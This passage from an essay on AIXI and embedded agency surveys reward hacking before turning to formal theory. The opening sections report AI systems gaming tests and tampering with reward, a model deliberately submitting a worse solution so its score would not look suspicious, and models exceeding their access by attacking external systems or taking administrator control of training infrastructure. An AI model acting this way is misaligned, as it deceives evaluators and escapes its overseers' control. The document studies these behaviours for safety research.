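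These results count against the simplest reading of Turner, in which training strengthens only the skills and goals of each task. They fit a possibility Turner left open, that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward because reward is what the tasks have in common.

They don't show that o3 was what Turner calls a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both, because o3 also finished the task when it broke its promise. In a simpler test that comes closer to showing this, the user asks for one kind of number, and a stray note in the prompt indicates that a different kind will score higher. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that o3 followed the note more often as its training went on. The late version sometimes did so even when the prompt stated that this would be misaligned,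 or that people would review its reasoning. It did not follow the note when the score was labelled a "cost" or "loss" instead of a reward. The released o3, which had been through safety training, followed the note less often than the late version.

Even so, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model valued reward for itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. AIXI's motive is known because its designers wrote it into the equation. The difference would matter after training, when there may be no grader. A model that valued reward for itself might keep trying to please an imagined grader, while one that had sought reward only to protect another goal could start pursuing that goal.

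In all these tests, the model only did what it expected a grader to reward. It had something like AIXI's motive for using the delusion box, but the tests didn't include such a box.

### Stealing answers and changing scores

When models get the chance to cheat, most of the well-known cases involve finding the answers. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to solve coding test problems. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Asking a model not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one model reward-hacked in 80% of its attempts. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and rose to 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only the methods the designer intended.

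In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. This did far more harm than a robot looking at a picture of coffee, but it is less like the delusion box, because a scoring program that gives points for a stolen answer is still working as designed.

Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation that is harder to classify. A version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model falsified what its evaluators would see but didn't tamper with its own observations. AIXI would do this only if it expected a suspicious score to reduce its later reward.

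In some experiments, models change their score as well as cheating in other ways. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models long tasks with several possible shortcuts. They could skip a check, guess the answer from information left nearby, or tamper with the functions used to evaluate them. Only the last is reward tampering, so a model's overall cheating rate on such a benchmark is weak evidence about the delusion box. In 72% of the cases where models cheated, they explained the cheating in their written reasoning, often as if it were a legitimate way to solve the problem. That seems more like a misguided attempt at the task than a desire for the reward signal.

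The 2024 experiment in the first table tested tampering directly. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that became easier and easier to cheat on. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, though nobody had trained them to. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training against cheating didn't eliminate it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds the result striking but notes that the series of tasks was artificial and that models might not learn to tamper under more natural conditions.

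Tampering can also become a model's normal way to score well. In coding experiments, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave a model in training permission to edit the tests that determined its reward, and the model learned to replace them with ones that always passed. The paper notes that real training systems don't usually allow this, and that removing the permission is easier than changing the model.

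Ring and Orseau's agents can always reach the box, whereas developers can try to keep a model away from its reward, though the model may get around their limits. Rogero reports that for more than two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out when the system crashed. It removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

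## Which assumption produces which failure?

AIXI computes outside its world, takes its goal from its percepts, and is incomputable. Any of these assumptions could cause its failures, and critics have blamed different ones. To find out which is responsible, we can compare agents that differ in only one of them and see whether the failure disappears. The anvil problem also suggested a cause that isn't specific to AIXI, which is that some mistakes made while learning are irreversible.

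| Puzzle | Dualism | Goal defined on percepts | Incomputability | Irreversible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil | Undecided | Only if rewards are negative | No | Yes |
| Delusion box | No | Yes | No | No |
| Simpleton gambit | Only if the offer is false | Only if the prize is reward without the task | No | Only if the offer is false |
| Counterfeit memory | Partly | Probably not | No | No |

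### Changing the goal

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal, yet it uses the delusion box to show itself a picture of coffee. So a goal about observations is enough to cause self-delusion. Hibbard's agent is as separate from its world as AIXI is, but its utility depends on the position of a switch instead of a picture of the switch, so it has a reason to keep looking at the real switch.

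The knowledge-seeking agent is also dualist and incomputable, but it refuses the box, so those properties aren't enough to make an agent use it. Its utility is a function of its history, so its goal is also defined on percepts, but it can't reach that goal by choosing its own percepts, because it learns nothing from a picture it has programmed. If the box can produce random images, though, the 2011 version of the agent can use them to reach its goal, which makes the box attractive. The cause of the failure is therefore a goal that the agent can satisfy by choosing what it perceives.

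The coffee robot's designers could try to use this by counting a picture of coffee only if the robot's record of its actions shows that the box was passing images through unchanged. The box would then be useless to the robot, but a photograph taped over the camera would still work, and the designers would have to think of every such trick in advance.

The survival agent's utility depends on whether its code is intact. Ring and Orseau expect it to avoid the delusion box, because it can't use false observations to detect threats to its code. The exception is an environment that rewrites the code of any agent that doesn't use the box.

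Changing the goal has less effect on the simpleton gambit. Suppose the robot wants real coffee on the desk, and the scientist offers to put a fresh cup there every morning if the robot becomes a simpleton. The robot should accept if it trusts the offer, just as a reward-maximiser would for a reward of 1. The percept goal does harm only when the scientist offers reward without the task being done, because the owner then gets a useless robot with a high score instead of coffee.

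A robot that wants real coffee might also drop the anvil, if it expects that doing so will bring more coffee. But a goal about the world does prevent one kind of self-destruction. An agent that gets only negative rewards may prefer to die because death ends them, while an agent that dislikes dirty floors gains nothing by dying, since the floors stay dirty.

Forging an agent's memory depends on predicting the agent, and a robot that makes coffee the same way every morning is as predictable as one that collects reward. Orseau and Ring also consider a reward-maximiser with enough added exploration to learn every environment. They expect forgery to work on this agent too if the forger can tell which steps it spends collecting reward, since those must still be most of its steps. They don't test an agent with goals about the world, so the table's entry is "probably not".

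### Making the agent computable

AIXItl is computable, but it compares policies as if each would run undisturbed, so the anvil argument applies to it too. It also can't predict itself by running a copy because, as Bensinger points out, it is too large to be one of its own hypotheses. The programs it considers can run for only $t$ steps per cycle, while AIXItl needs about $t\cdot2^l$. If $t$ is a million and $l$ is 100, a program has $10^6$ steps to reproduce a calculation that takes about $10^{36}$. At best, the program could find a shortcut that predicts some of AIXItl's behavior.

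Reflective AIXI is incomputable, but it can consider agents exactly like itself. Its reward still arrives as part of the percept, so the delusion box is worth as much to it as to AIXI. The Gödel machine is computable, but Ring and Orseau note that its design wouldn't prevent an agent from using the box either, since doing so can provably increase expected utility.

Incomputability has even less to do with the gambit, since an agent could weigh the scientist's offer on a pocket calculator.

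An agent may be safer from memory forgery if it is incomputable. No computable forger can predict AIXI in every situation, but one with enough time could predict AIXItl by running a copy of it.

### Moving the agent into the world

The space-time-embedded agent has no private tape, but its designers can still choose any utility function. If utility is a number stored in the agent's block of memory, the best starting program is the one that gets the number set highest, by whatever means. Orseau and Ring also allow utility to depend on things outside the block, such as the total number of live cells in the Game of Life. Changing the number in the block would then achieve nothing by itself. The incentive to fake the number therefore comes from the choice of utility function, not from embedding alone.

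Bensinger has suggested that dualism could cause a different kind of delusion. A dualist agent that wanted paperclips might edit its camera feed and believe it had changed reality. Hibbard's agent could discover this mistake by turning the box off and looking at the switch again. An agent that never made this comparison might be fooled, but an embedded agent would need the same evidence to avoid the mistake.

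The anvil is harder to test. Cyan had argued that AIXI's best program might be a simulation of the physical world, and later worked out where dualism could enter it. The program simulates everything up to the voltages on AIXI's input wires, but takes the voltages on the output wires from whichever action AIXI is considering. Even if a laser cuts the simulated chip in half, AIXI's chosen action still appears on the output wires. Cyan was not certain that Hutter's definition works this way. Another program could ignore AIXI's actions once the chip is broken, but nobody has shown which program would have more weight, so the table lists the anvil as "undecided".

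More information about the hardware might not help. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes a scanner that reports the state of each of AIXItl's transistors. Rob replies that AIXItl could learn to predict the scanner perfectly and still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories.

"Dualism" covers two assumptions. AIXI has no hypothesis that contains its own computation, and it expects to take the best action at every future step. In the contaminated room, the second assumption causes the harm. Reflective AIXI gives up only the first and still goes back into the room, while Self-AIXI gives up only the second and stays in the corridor.

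Dualism explains why an agent never suspects that its memory is forged, because it treats its history as if it were on a private tape. An agent that asks which worlds could have given it this memory can consider the possibility, but it may still be unable to tell a consistent forgery from the truth. In the world that keeps resetting the agent's memory to "0", every deterministic agent fails, even if it suspects forgery.

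### Making mistakes reversible

If a technician replaces AIXI's computer within a minute of any accident and restores its memory, AIXI loses at most a minute by dropping an anvil on itself, and it learns that doing so brings no reward. This solves the anvil problem without changing AIXI. An embedded agent that has never seen anything crushed could still drop an anvil on itself. No learner can avoid every trap of this kind, because dropping the anvil destroys the agent in one possible world and not dropping it destroys the agent in another.

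The agent can reprogram the delusion box at any step, so the box is not a trap of this kind. Forged memories can do permanent damage, but someone can forge them even if the agent makes no mistake.

The gambit shows how two causes can combine. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the offer is genuine, and that the agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.5 per step. Refusing is worth 500. The value of accepting depends on whether the damage from a false offer is permanent:

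| How the agent plans | Damage lasts one step | Damage is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to keep choosing well | Accepts, and expects about 550 correctly | Accepts, expecting about 550, but the true value is 100 |
| Predicts what a simpleton would do | Accepts, and expects about 550 correctly | Refuses, and gets 500 |

The agent makes a mistake only when it plans as AIXI does and the damage is permanent. Changing either would prevent the mistake.

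Another failure is that the reward-maximiser behaves like a survival agent. This requires both a goal defined over percepts and an agent that understands that its code is part of the world. The reward-maximiser would have no reason to protect its code if nobody could change it. If it wanted real coffee, it might still protect its code, but it would also make coffee. Giving up dualism therefore makes this failure possible, because an agent can't plan to stop others from changing its code unless it knows they can.

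### Is dualism the root of the problem?

Bensinger thinks that AIXI's method of learning is a poor foundation for artificial intelligence because it is Cartesian, not because it is incomputable. He gives three signs of this. AIXI can't expect to die, it cares only about its own percepts (which he calls "preference solipsism"), and it has no interest in improving itself.

The tests support Bensinger about incomputability but not about preference solipsism. Hibbard's agent is dualist and cares about the world, and it is possible for an embedded agent to care only about a number in its memory. Bensinger agreed that a dualist agent could want paperclips, but added that it couldn't have goals about things missing from its hypotheses. For example, AIXI couldn't have the goal of keeping its own reasoning accurate, since none of its hypotheses contains that reasoning. This limitation is real, but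 it doesn't explain why AIXI uses the box.

The commenter jimrandomh blamed the percept goal instead. He argued that an agent whose utility depended on a model of the world could find itself in that model, and the problem of modelling itself would vanish. The contaminated room is a counterexample. If the robot wanted clean floors instead of reward but still planned as AIXI does, it would still expect to scrub, so it would go back in and drop the brush.

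V_V, who compared the anvil problem to Sokoban, thought dualism might matter only for self-modification. He saw reward tampering, too, as a general problem of learning from reward. He added that AIXI has no need to improve itself, but a real machine might. AIXItl, for instance, could save an enormous amount of time with a better search, but it never considers replacing the one it has. People could reward it for upgrading its hardware, but in Bensinger's dialogue, Rob objects that it would learn only which movements make people press the reward button.

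V_V was right about the delusion box and may be right about the anvil. But dualism also causes problems when the agent modifies nothing, as when radiation changes its actions or someone forges its memory. Even the Gödel machine, which was designed to modify itself, can't predict that other people will change its code, according to Orseau and Ring. They allow one exception, in which outsiders submit new code with a proof that it is better and the machine checks the proof before adopting the code.

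A better self-model doesn't fully explain self-improvement either. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat self-improvement, because the agent already has unlimited computing power.

In the comments on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, Bensinger's readers discussed an agent with neither dualist hypotheses nor a percept goal. It uses updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which treats a decision as a mathematical fact about what a calculation outputs. Such facts have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. The agent looks through every universe it considers possible for things that depend on its calculation, and works out what would happen in each universe if the calculation gave a different output. It then picks the output whose consequences it prefers.

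Such an agent can foresee that dropping an anvil on its chip would leave it with less influence over the world, so it would usually choose not to. It also has no reward signal to fake, because its preferences are about the universes themselves.

Yudkowsky thought this solved only part of the problem. The agent still needs a way to recognise its own calculation inside a universe and to decide how probable each universe is. With the equation he used, the agent also chose among rules that turn sensory data into actions, and he asked how it would adjust if someone gave it a new sensor. Like AIXI, the agent could still drop the anvil if it gave too much weight to universes where anvils bring good fortune.

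## Is AIXI a standard of optimality or a design?

One defence of AIXI against all of these puzzles is that it was never a plan for a machine. Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI is "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Bringsjord (2018), in *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treats Hutter's equation as a formal model of what AI researchers should build, not a blueprint for building it.

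AIXI is usually compared to exhaustive search in chess. A program that searched every possible game to its end would play perfectly. No computer will ever finish that search, but chess programs approximate it. In his 2003 article, Hutter pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not be enough to program a machine to survive in nature. Programmers would also need a definition of the problem, and he offered AIXI as one. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, hopes that AIXI will guide the builders of general intelligence as exhaustive search guided the builders of chess programs.

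Physicists reason in a similar way about an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Real molecules do have a size, but that doesn't refute the gas law. On this view, the question of what happens when an anvil lands on AIXI's computer doesn't count against AIXI as a standard of optimality, because the definition of AIXI leaves out the computer.

The defense works well against Soares's Botworld game, which depends on how someone installs AIXItl in a robot, but not against the delusion box, because an agent that uses the box is doing what AIXI's equation ranks highest. If AIXI defines the best behavior, using the box is the best behavior.

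AIXI's defenders also use it as more than a standard. Catt argues that better and better approximations of AIXI will eventually lead to practical general intelligence, and proposes AIXI as a model of how such a system will act. The 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues includes approximations for readers to program. In 2012, Hutter asked what a robot controlled by AIXI would do if let loose in society. He thought it would probably kill itself if its upbringing had led it to expect maximum reward after death, and probably wouldn't if it expected the minimum. His list of open questions includes whether curiosity might kill AIXI.

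### What is AIXI best at?

In chess, perfect play means getting at least the best result that the position guarantees, whoever the opponent is. It is harder to say what AIXI guarantees.

Hutter's first answer was Pareto optimality, which a policy has if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that every other policy is too.

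A robot that never moves is Pareto optimal, because no cleverer policy does at least as well in every computable environment. Any cleverer policy must move at some point. There is a computable environment that leads both policies to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for staying still and 0 forever for moving, so the robot does better there. By the same argument, it is Pareto optimal for an agent to drop an anvil on its own computer at the first opportunity.

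A second answer uses the measure of intelligence that Orseau and Ring adapted for embedded agents. Legg and Hutter had proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a measure that didn't depend on any particular task, because machines find some traditional tests, such as mental arithmetic, trivially easy. A policy $\pi$ gets the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu$$

where $w_\nu$ is the universal prior's weight for environment $\nu$, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the policy's expected discounted reward there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest score by construction, since the sum is exactly what it maximises. The score is only as meaningful as the weights, and the weights depend on the choice of universal machine.

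Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of universal machine matters. In their example, the first action leads either to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every deterministic policy scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. So whatever AIXI does first, someone can choose a different universal machine for the test that gives AIXI a score of almost 0. On yet another machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible intelligence score.

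### A prior that frightens the agent

The universal machine also affects what AIXI does. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy $\pi$, such as sitting still, and any universal mixture $\xi$. They construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but sends it to hell the first time it does anything else. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

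where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is a genuine universal prior.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and a robot would expect an average reward of 0.3 per step from sitting still. After dividing by the total weight, its choice looks like this:

| Hypothesis | Share of the weight | Value of sitting still | Value of getting up |
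|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu$, with hell for getting up | 10/11 | 0.3 | 0 |
| $\xi$, the original mixture | 1/11 | 0.3 | At most 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 0.3 | At most 0.09 |

The robot sits still. As long as it does, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative weights. The robot would have to get up to find out whether hell exists, and it might do so only if it came to expect a reward of less than about 0.09 per step from sitting.

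This prior is closer to an ordinary one than it looks. Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the original machine need only about four extra bits to run on the new one. In pure prediction, Hutter's bound from the first section implies that four extra bits add at most about 1.4 to the total squared error. But the same change may prevent the robot from getting any reward except the one for sitting still.

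A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than chance. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the prior keeps it on a policy that gets only every third bit right. Its average reward is then 1/3, while guessing by coin flip would average 1/2. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem, because the threat of future punishment can't deter it.

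The theorem also confirms that someone with a free choice of universal machine could make AIXI drop the anvil at the first opportunity, or leave it alone for as long as they like. It doesn't show what AIXI would do with an ordinary one.

Nobody has managed to define a natural universal machine, though insisting on one is an obvious reply. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the ranking he wanted doesn't exist. Another option is to require short translations to and from a reference machine, but the choice of reference machine then matters. The dogmatic machine may also pass this test, since the translations are short when the policy is as simple as sitting still.

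Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that may still serve as a gold standard. If so, it differs from perfect chess as a standard, because the best move in chess doesn't depend on a choice of prior.

### Doing well in the end

A bad prior would matter less if experience eventually corrected it. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$, with probability one,

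$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve from that point on. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap tends to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

AIXI has neither property. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can remain suboptimal, and extended the result to any prior fixed in advance. Catt writes that AIXI will eventually do as well as the best agent for its environment, but reports Orseau's contrary result in the same chapter. AIXI does learn the value of the policy it follows. The frightened robot, for example, correctly predicts the rewards of sitting still.

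Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* how a sensible Bayesian agent can stop exploring too soon. We can picture their example as a button and a lever. The button always gives a reward of 0.5, while the lever gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the lever always giving 0, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and the remaining 1/4 to later starting times. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, and values are scaled so that a reward of 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5.

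Pulling the lever once at the start, and going back to the button if it fails, is worth

$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac34\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.5=0.5875$$

This is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore. Now suppose it pulls the lever at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the lever will ever pay is down to 1/103, and another pull is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx 0.455$$

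The agent goes back to the button permanently. If the lever starts giving a reward of 1 at step 200, the agent will still keep collecting 0.5 from the button.

Other agents avoid this by exploring more than Bayesian planning would. Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp explores whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a slowly shrinking threshold, and is weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter's 2015 list of standards marked strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but Catt notes that the proof applies only to deterministic agents. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which explores at random, with a probability that rises with the amount it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon is bounded. Whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can be is an open question.

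### Exploring until something breaks

Cohen and colleagues then proved that meeting this standard is dangerous. Their theorem assumes that the real environment has no heaven, meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

The proof first shows that such an agent has to try everything over and over. Suppose a robot keeps finding itself near a cliff and has stepped off four times, surviving each fall. Consider a world exactly like the real one, except that the fifth step off the cliff leads to heaven. That world is computable and fits everything the robot has seen. If the robot never steps off again, it will miss heaven in that world and so fail the standard. It therefore has to step off a fifth time, and by the same argument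 a sixth, and so on without end.

If each fall has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 1,000 falls is at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, and this goes to zero as the number of falls grows. The robot can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops getting opportunities to fall. Cohen and colleagues count this as incapacitation, and compare it to a psychiatric hospital taking away patients' pens so that they can't hurt themselves. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which opportunities for self-destruction may continue but can't remain regular.

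The theorem doesn't depend on a particular definition of destruction, which could mean a reward of 0 forever or percepts that the agent's actions no longer affect. It also applies whether or not the agent understands that it runs on a computer. An embedded agent with the same guarantee in the same class of environments would have to step off the cliff just as often.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have jumped to find out.

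The standard also compares an agent with the best that anyone could do from its present position, so an agent in a trap it can't escape counts as optimal because nobody could do better from there. Leike and Hutter had already objected that an agent could meet the weak standard by walking into traps.

AIXI's failure to meet either standard may therefore be a strength. Cohen and colleagues say that when AIXI decides more exploration isn't worth the risk, this "seems like reasonable behavior". But AIXI's prior determines when it stops exploring, and the frightened robot's prior made it stop before it had tried anything.

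Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose a more modest goal than asymptotic optimality, which is to do at least as well as a mentor, who might be a person. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to the mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually meets this goal and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a small simulated world with traps, Mentee did better than both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. This gives some mathematical support to the idea of raising AIXI under supervision, though Mentee is only as safe as the mentor it learns from.

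### Is it the right ideal?

Even AIXI's method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, is a disputed ideal. Hilary Putnam observed in the 1960s that for any predictor a computer can run, someone can write a program that always outputs the symbol the predictor considers less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses a generalisation of this argument to show that Solomonoff's approach can't meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor. He also questions whether it is a useful ideal for machine learning.

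Bensinger objects to AIXI's dualism instead, and wants "a more naturalistic ideal". Demski and Garrabrant make a similar case with Emmy, their embedded agent. Alexei's video game lacks much of what makes her situation difficult, so Emmy couldn't learn what to do from a perfect account of how Alexei should play.

The ideal gas law is useful because real gases follow it more closely as they get thinner. AIXI idealises the agent in two ways, by giving it unlimited computing power and by placing it outside its world. A real machine gets closer to the first ideal as its computer improves, but it remains part of the world however much computing power it has. In the game where Omega measures Rob's temperature, more calculation makes the result worse. The gas law also can't predict rain, because an ideal gas never condenses into a liquid.

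Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, is one attempt to replace AIXI. In an infra-Bayesian theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, like the credal sets described earlier, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. The agent can therefore have a hypothesis about part of the world and leave the rest open, which suits an agent too small to model the whole world. In the physicalist version, hypotheses describe the universe as a whole, with no special place for the agent's inputs and outputs. They also describe the results of computations, including the agent's own program. The theory specifies which computations a given universe runs, and the agent's goals are about those computations.

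Such an agent can represent an anvil as something that would stop the universe from running its program. An awkward consequence of the theory is that an agent that follows it can't prefer that a computation not run, so it couldn't, for example, want to prevent a simulation of someone suffering. Wyeth and Hutter consider the theory a more extreme departure from AIXI than the variants they study, and set it aside.

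### Building on AIXI

Wyeth thinks that the philosophical problems with AIXI are overstated, and that theories of embedded agents should start from it. Modest changes have already helped. Hardened AIXI can learn that something interferes with its actions, and reflective AIXI can consider agents like itself. Wyeth suspects that some critics abandon a framework at the first philosophical difficulty because they prefer inventing new frameworks. Joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and percepts together, is one idea they passed over. Wyeth and Hutter say that people usually assumed it would fail, but that nobody seems to have analysed it in detail.

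It is possible to admire AIXI and still want to replace its framework, as Orseau does. In his interview with MIRI, he called AIXI a "tour de force" for uniting learning, planning and exploration in one simple definition, and said that nobody who fails to see this can hope to solve the problem of general intelligence. By then, he and Ring had proposed their own framework without AIXI's dualism.

Wyeth's argument is a good reason to keep working with Hutter's mathematics, but it weakens the claim that AIXI already defines the best behavior. In the contaminated room example, hardened AIXI departs from the usual definition, yet it earns more reward than standard AIXI does with the same prior and the same faulty machine.

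Wyeth also replies that the critics may be asking a question with no single right answer. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of the best embedded agent. Orseau and Ring's definition comes closest, but it leaves the crucial probabilities unspecified. AIXI has a milder form of the same problem, since Hutter's equation defines a different agent for each choice of universal machine.
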